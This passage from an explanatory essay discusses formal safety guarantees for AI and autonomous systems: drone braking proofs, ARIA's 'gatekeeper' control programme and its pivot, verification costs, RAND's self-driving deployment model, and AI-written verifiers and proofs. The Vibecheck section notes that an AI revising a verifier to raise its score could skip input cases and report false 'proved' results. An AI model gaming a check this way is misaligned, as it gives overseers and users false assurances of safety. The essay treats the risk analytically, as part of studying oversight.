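The proof requires only a limit on how wind affects braking, not a model of turbulence, so the reply to Dickson's first objection works here. If the wind exceeds 12 m/s on one flight in 10,000, the proof doesn't apply to those flights. The guarantee is then at most one violation in 10,000 flights, plus an allowance for the other assumptions. The wind frequency comes from weather records, so Dickson is right that the result is partly an estimate, though it is still useful.

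The data requirement is also modest. The guard needs the drone's position to within 5 metres, which satellite navigation usually provides. Near tall buildings or a jamming device, the error can be much larger, so the guard would need another sensor to detect it.

Dickson's objection about the particular machine is harder to answer. A heavy parcel or a cracked propeller might reduce braking to 2 m/s². The drone would then need 76.25 metres to stop and could end up almost 19 metres inside the forbidden area, even though the proof would still be valid for a drone that brakes normally. A digital signature can confirm that the drone runs the verified program but can't detect a crack, whereas a short braking test after take-off could. In *Safeguarded AI*, the current plan of a British programme to develop these methods, Ammann accepts that users need good reason to believe that a proof concerns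 the system in question, and she lists this among the problems that require further work.

If the specification is instead "the drone never injures anyone", a model that is certain to include every possibility has to allow for people anywhere outdoors and for a motor failure at any moment. Under that model no flight over a town is safe. The over-approximation is sound but useless, because the only plan that passes is to stay on the ground. The critic who objected to monitoring also had this problem in mind, and called the claim that sound approximations can be both feasible and informative "risible". That is too harsh for the airport boundary but about right for injuries, because the drone can fly only if its perception system detects the people below or if engineers accept a small probability of harm. Either way, the guarantee becomes mainly statistical.

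The argument about machines that make DNA divides in the same way. Hatfield-Dodds takes Tegmark and Omohundro to want a proof that a DNA sequence is safe for humans, which he says would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". But one of their examples is a machine that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Such a machine needs to do little more than compare each order with a list, and a verifier can handle a program that compares text. The proof is only as good as the list and the rule for what counts as a match. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past the screening software that DNA suppliers use. After an update, the software still missed about 3% of the versions most likely to work.

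### ARIA's change of direction

The largest public test of these ideas was supposed to take place in Britain. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research, set aside £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI, first directed by David Dalrymple. In early 2024, the plan was to build a *gatekeeper*, a system that would let a powerful AI's decisions through only with a mathematical guarantee, and then have teams demonstrate it in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* stated that success would depend on showing that the gatekeeper worked in a safety-critical domain.

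In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine teams would work on methods for such applications. In November, ARIA cancelled the £18 million part of the programme that was to develop the machine learning and moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the abilities a special team would have developed were going to arrive anyway.

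ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications. The demonstrations were meant to show a safer way to give people access to powerful AI. According to ARIA, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers much less protection if anyone can get a comparable model without one. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, added in the revised plan of May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

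The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. It is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help prove that important software and hardware are secure, including the code on millions of Android devices. Another call offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds such software or hardware, and the next deadline for proposals is 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

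A programme run by the American defence agency DARPA from 2012 to 2017 is a good precedent for this work. It produced verified flight-control software for several vehicles, including a helicopter that carries people. Expert attackers could not break into it. The guarantee covered the software, not whether the helicopter would fly safely in a storm. Dickson's first two objections have little force against such a proof, because a program, unlike the weather, is already precisely defined. The specification can still be wrong, however. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, writes that getting specifications and assumptions right for real systems "remains genuinely hard".

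The existing projects on physical applications are continuing to their planned end. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of them, and identified promising uses. ARIA's account of the programme does not describe any gatekeeper that already controls a physical system under a quantitative guarantee. ARIA changed direction before attempting the main demonstration, so the programme has neither confirmed nor refuted the original claim. It has moved towards the kind of system for which even the critics expect proofs to work. Ammann hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. However, the programme ends in 2027, and she leaves open whether there will be another call for applications that year.

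## What do the guarantees cost?

ARIA is funding research on AI-written proofs because proving software correct has so far taken specialists years. The best-documented case is seL4, the verified *kernel* used in DARPA's verified helicopter. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program may do.

### Expert labour

seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, put the proof that this code meets its specification at 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line. With design, documentation and programming, the kernel took about 25 person-years, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The group thinks it could repeat the work in under 10, because the first attempt included a lot of new research and tools.

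*Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) puts the total cost of the seL4 kernel at less than $400 per line, or up to $3.5 million, excluding one-off investments in tools. That is only two to three times the cost of a similar kernel without a proof. Trustworthy Systems cites an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a demanding security certification, which it says would give less assurance. All these comparisons come from people who built seL4 and want others to adopt such methods. Kernels are also small, and a larger program might cost more per line.

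*Cost of highly safety critical software*, by the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2018), gives estimates of how many lines of aircraft software are completed per day at each development level. The estimates come from an industry report on flight-critical radio communications. The last column below shows the effort these rates imply for a program of 100,000 lines, assuming that the rates are per developer and that a year has 220 working days.

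| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Lines per day | Person-years for 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 3–12 | 38–152 |
| B | hazardous | 8–20 | 23–57 |
| C | major | 15–40 | 11–30 |
| D | minor | 25–64 | 7–18 |

If a second seL4 took 10 person-years, the work would progress at about four lines a day, which is within the range for level A. So for conventional software, a proof may take about as much work as the strictest development process. The estimates are rough, though. They predate the current standard, DO-178C, and the same report contains less pessimistic ones.

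Estimates of the cost in money differ widely. Synopsys, which sells software for checking code, estimates that certification costs $25 to $100 per line, and up to twice that for the most critical code. Hilderman (2014), in *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification*, writes that the previous standard raised costs by 20–40% and that DO-178C can raise them further. That increase is far smaller than the gap between levels A and D in the table, probably because the increase depends on how carefully a company worked before. According to a study sponsored by the FAA, the cost of compliance is "generally high", but the standards have helped to produce software with an excellent record in service.

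None of these rates applies to a neural network, because its code is short and its millions of parameters are learned rather than written line by line. Engineers instead spend their time on the specification, the training data and the model of the machine.

### Computing, testing and data

Computation is cheap compared with labour. In the 2026 competition for verifiers, the time limits on the regular track add up to 132 hours per tool, so 13 tools could use about 1,700 hours. Ladner and colleagues call the cost of renting the machines high but give no total. At an assumed $3 an hour, 1,700 hours would cost about $5,000, which is less than an engineer's monthly salary in many countries. At the same rate, the 35 days of computing that ended in timeouts on the certified networks would have cost about $2,500.

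These sums are small partly because the competition's rules limit how long each set of problems may take. Spending more doesn't necessarily settle a harder problem. For a machine with 12 state variables, splitting every starting range in half creates 4,096 cases, so a $100 calculation would become one of about $400,000.

Testing has no standard price, because a test case can be anything from a simulated encounter to a patient. If a test mile costs one dollar, the 275 million miles without a death in Kalra and Paddock's calculation would cost $275 million, and showing a death rate ten times lower would cost $2.75 billion. In medicine, testing often takes a long time. The Swedish mammography trial needed more than 100,000 women and two years of follow-up, and more money could not have shortened the follow-up because interval cancers take time to appear.

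### Paying again after each change

A later addition to seL4 shows how a change can break a finished proof. Klein and colleagues spent 40.7 person-months proving that programs running on the kernel cannot read each other's secrets. Almost half of that time, 18.5 person-months, went into changing the existing specification and repairing the earlier proofs to fit it. Reusing those proofs still saved work, since they estimate that starting from the code would have taken at least 20 person-years.

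Retraining a neural network changes most of its parameters, but engineers don't have to repair the verifier by hand. If the specification stays the same, they run the verifier again on the new network and pay only for the computation. If the new network fails verification, they have to train it again.

Results from road tests and clinical trials are much harder to reuse. Koopman warns in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that every software update, equipment change or expansion to a new area can make past driving data less predictive. A company that updates its cars monthly can therefore spend heavily on evidence that is partly out of date by the time the company has it.

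Regulators' fees are a minor part of the cost. In the 2025 financial year, the FDA charged $24,335 to review an ordinary application for a medical device that resembles one already on sale. Collecting the clinical data for such an application can easily cost more. If the FDA approves a manufacturer's plan for future updates, the manufacturer doesn't have to submit a new application for each one, but it still has to run the tests in the plan.

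### Who pays

The developer pays for most of this at first and recovers what it can through the price. Regulators pay for their own experts, partly from fees and partly from taxes. Users also get worse performance, because certified training lowers a network's accuracy and a cautious guard makes cars keep longer gaps.

If the developer spends less on gathering evidence, someone else has to find the faults. With the Epic Sepsis Model, hospital patients bore the risk until outside researchers tested it. On the road, those at risk include pedestrians who never bought the car or agreed to the experiment, and who have no say in how much its maker spends on testing.

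### Delay as a cost

People can also be harmed while they wait for a guarantee. By Waymo's own comparison, its cars had about 840 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. The fleet now drives 4 million miles a week, so at that rate it has about 12 fewer injury crashes a week. If the comparison is right and people drove those miles instead, keeping the fleet off the road for a month would lead to about 50 more injury crashes.

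The best-known version of this argument is *The Enemy of Good*, which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND published in 2017. They compared a policy of allowing self-driving cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Their model is simple. The number of road deaths in year $t$ is essentially

$$D_t = M_t\,\big[(1-s_t)\,h_t + s_t\,a_t\big]$$

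where $M_t$ is the number of miles everyone drives, $s_t$ is the share driven by self-driving cars, and $h_t$ and $a_t$ are the deaths per mile for human drivers and self-driving cars. The difference from a future without self-driving cars is the number of lives saved. As Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain, the model doesn't predict how fast people will buy the cars or how fast the cars will improve. Users supply these assumptions, along with others, such as whether cars already sold can be upgraded.

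Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes their conclusion that the 10% policy saved more lives in the short term "in nearly all conditions", and in the long term under every combination they explored.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, sales start in 2040 with cars that are already nearly perfect. These cars account for 80% of miles after only 30 years, but save just 580,000 lives by 2070.

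### Which assumptions matter

A rough calculation comes close to both figures. Its assumptions are that an average of 52,000 Americans a year would die on the roads without self-driving cars (up from 37,000 in 2016 because people travel more), that adoption and safety increase linearly, and that improvements reach cars already sold. The first two rows below are RAND's scenarios, and the others change one or two assumptions.

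| Start of sales | Safety compared with human drivers | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10% safer, rising to 90% by 2035 | 1,090,000 |
| 2040 | 90% safer from the start | 560,000 |
| 2020 | 10% safer until 2040, then 90% | 960,000 |
| 2020 | 10% more dangerous until 2040, then 90% safer | 920,000 |
| 2030 | 90% safer from the start | 940,000 |
| 2020, but a backlash removes the cars from 2025 to 2045 | 90% safer when sales resume | 390,000 |

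Faster learning, which advocates often cite as a reason to deploy self-driving cars early, accounts for little of the benefit calculated in *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*. This is so even though the calculation assumes that, at least in the early years, most improvement comes from miles on real roads. Even if the early cars did not improve at all for 20 years, selling them in 2020 would save far more lives than waiting until 2040. People take decades to replace their cars, so a later start leaves fewer safe cars on the road when the technology is good.

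Learning matters more for how long the wait lasts. If small test fleets could make the cars nearly perfect by 2030, waiting would lead to about 150,000 additional deaths instead of more than 500,000. Waymo's record suggests that this is at least partly possible, because it achieved its low injury crash rate with a company-owned fleet of a few thousand cars rather than millions of privately owned ones. But Waymo also needed years of driving on public roads, and its cars still run only in selected cities.

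The last row is the strongest reason for caution. Kalra herself said that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and cause "the greatest loss of life over time". She expected the right answer to lie between cars slightly better than average and cars that are nearly perfect. RAND also disclosed that her husband had co-founded Nuro, a self-driving car company, and stated that neither he nor his companies influenced the report. The dispute is about the assumptions rather than the arithmetic, which is easy to check.

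### Who bears the risk of going early

Nobody can know before sales begin that a car is 10% safer. By the usual statistics, confirming such a small reduction in deaths would take more than 20 billion miles of driving. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) points out that developers have to decide whether to deploy using measures that predict safety, because the measures that confirm it are available only after deployment. A car that its maker believes to be 10% safer may be 10% more dangerous. In the table's fourth row, that mistake causes about 21,000 deaths by 2040, although an early start is still better in total.

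The total number of deaths also doesn't show who dies. Koopman imagines robotaxis that protect their passengers perfectly but triple the risk to pedestrians. Total deaths could fall, while people who cannot afford a ride would be in more danger than before. In another of his thought experiments, self-driving cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a marked crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He doubts the public would accept this, and he doesn't think it would be unreasonable to refuse.

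Defenders of early deployment can answer that delay also harms people who did not consent to it. This is a good reply to anyone who treats delay as harmless, but it doesn't answer Koopman's objection that lower total harm is necessary but not enough. He proposes that a car meet several conditions together, including causing no more harm overall than human drivers, not shifting substantial risk onto one group, and obeying traffic rules. Cars could meet these conditions without being nearly perfect, and some of the conditions are much quicker to check than a death rate. For example, a developer can test whether its cars stop for school buses without waiting for collision data.

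Cheap rides could also increase traffic. If cars are 10% safer per mile but people travel 15% more, deaths rise by 3.5%. Kalra and Groves include extra travel among the model's inputs, but per-mile safety figures don't account for it.

### A verifier written by an AI

If AI made proofs cheap and fast to produce, there would be less reason to choose between evidence and speed. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition for verifiers, is the clearest sign that this is happening. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning they described what they wanted and the AI wrote the program.

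Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems on the regular track, compared with 3,164 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which a large team has developed over years of published research. It also came second on the extended track, and it was one of five tools that received no penalty for an incorrect result. The same university group entered its older verifier, nnenum, which came 11th with 1,378 problems settled and 58 penalties. nnenum ran without a graphics processor and on about half as many sets of problems, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

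The task suited an AI unusually well. The main techniques were already published, many of the problems were public, and a program could score each attempt. Wehbe and Bak are also experts who knew which techniques to combine. The result therefore shows that AI can greatly reduce the work of building a verifier when specialists direct it, but not that a car maker could do the same without specialists.

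Vibecheck's clean record in the competition does not guarantee that its 1,947 proofs are correct, because a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. If a bug makes the program skip part of the input range, the program outputs "proved" slightly sooner, without a crash or warning. The risk is greater when an AI revises a program to raise its score, because skipping cases can raise the score. People wrote most of the other tools and made such mistakes too, but they at least had to think about each step as they wrote the code.

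Checking a verifier's proofs takes less work than reading all its code. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, describes the checker for proofs produced by the verifier Marabou. With such a checker, an AI can rewrite the rest of the verifier any number of times.

### Proofs written by an AI

Language models can also write proofs about ordinary programs. The largest test is a benchmark that Sergiu Bursuc, Max Tegmark and colleagues published in September 2025. For each of its 12,504 formal specifications, a model has to write a program and prove that it meets the specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus (a system for proving programs in Rust) and 27% in Lean. The rates differ partly because Dafny passes much of the reasoning to an automatic solver, whereas Lean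 needs more of the proof spelled out.

The best result on an older set of Dafny problems, which supply the program and leave only the proof to write, rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. VERINA, a harder test from May 2025, has 189 programming tasks in Lean. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% of them but proved only 3.6% in a single attempt. Both sets of results come from 2025 models, and current models are much stronger, so they would probably score higher.

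Most of the tasks are short programs, while the seL4 proof has about 200,000 lines, and changing one can break many others. Some evidence also comes from AI-controlled machines. Claude Code needed only minutes to write the Lean proofs for the drone that flies along a wall. In such cases a failed attempt does little harm, because Lean rejects a wrong proof and the AI can try again.

If AI had done 90% of the proof work on seL4, the human effort on proofs would have fallen from 20 person-years to two, and the whole project from 25 to seven. Automating the remaining proof work would have saved only two more, because design, documentation and programming took the other five. As proofs take less effort, the other work makes up a larger share of the total.

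### What stays expensive

Klein and colleagues list three ways a security proof can fail: its logic is wrong, its assumptions are unrealistic, or the proved property "does not mean what one thought it did". A proof checker catches errors in the logic, no matter who wrote the proof, but it can't detect the other two faults. For example, seL4's proof that programs can't read each other's secrets doesn't model time, so a program could still learn something by measuring how long an operation takes, even though the theorem would remain true.

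Choosing the right property therefore still needs people who understand the task. In VERINA's tests, o4-mini wrote a sound and complete specification for only 51% of the tasks, although these were small and well described. For neural networks, the notation adds more work. Cordeiro and colleagues show that the one-line condition for local robustness takes a couple of thousand lines in the format that verifiers used, and hardly anyone will read those lines for mistakes. They also found that the documentation of the standard file format explains a basic operation of image networks in one sentence, with no mathematical definition. AI could help to write and test such definitions, but someone has to decide what they should mean.

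Work is also needed to close the gap between the verified network and the program on the chip. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents 912 test problems for tools that examine the actual code, including its rounding. The largest network in the set has 170,000 parameters, far fewer than a car's vision system needs. Better AI programmers may well improve these tools, since this is another task where a computer can check much of the result.

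AI will not reduce the time and money needed for real-world measurements in the same way. An AI can write the proof that a car stops in time if its brakes slow it at 6 m/s², but someone has to test worn brakes on wet roads to find out whether they slow it that much. An AI can also plan a clinical trial and analyse the results, but researchers still have to wait two years to find out whether the patients are ill.

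In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark suggests a way around part of the problem. Engineers would use a powerful neural network to discover an algorithm, have AI turn that algorithm into ordinary software with a proof, and deploy the software instead of the network. He conjectures that more intelligent AI will be able to extract a larger share of a network's knowledge. This seems realistic for a controller that keeps a car a safe distance behind another, because engineers can already state the required gap. A program that recognises cyclists would be harder. Even if AI could extract it as readable code, the proof would need a definition of what a cyclist looks like to a camera, which nobody knows how to write.
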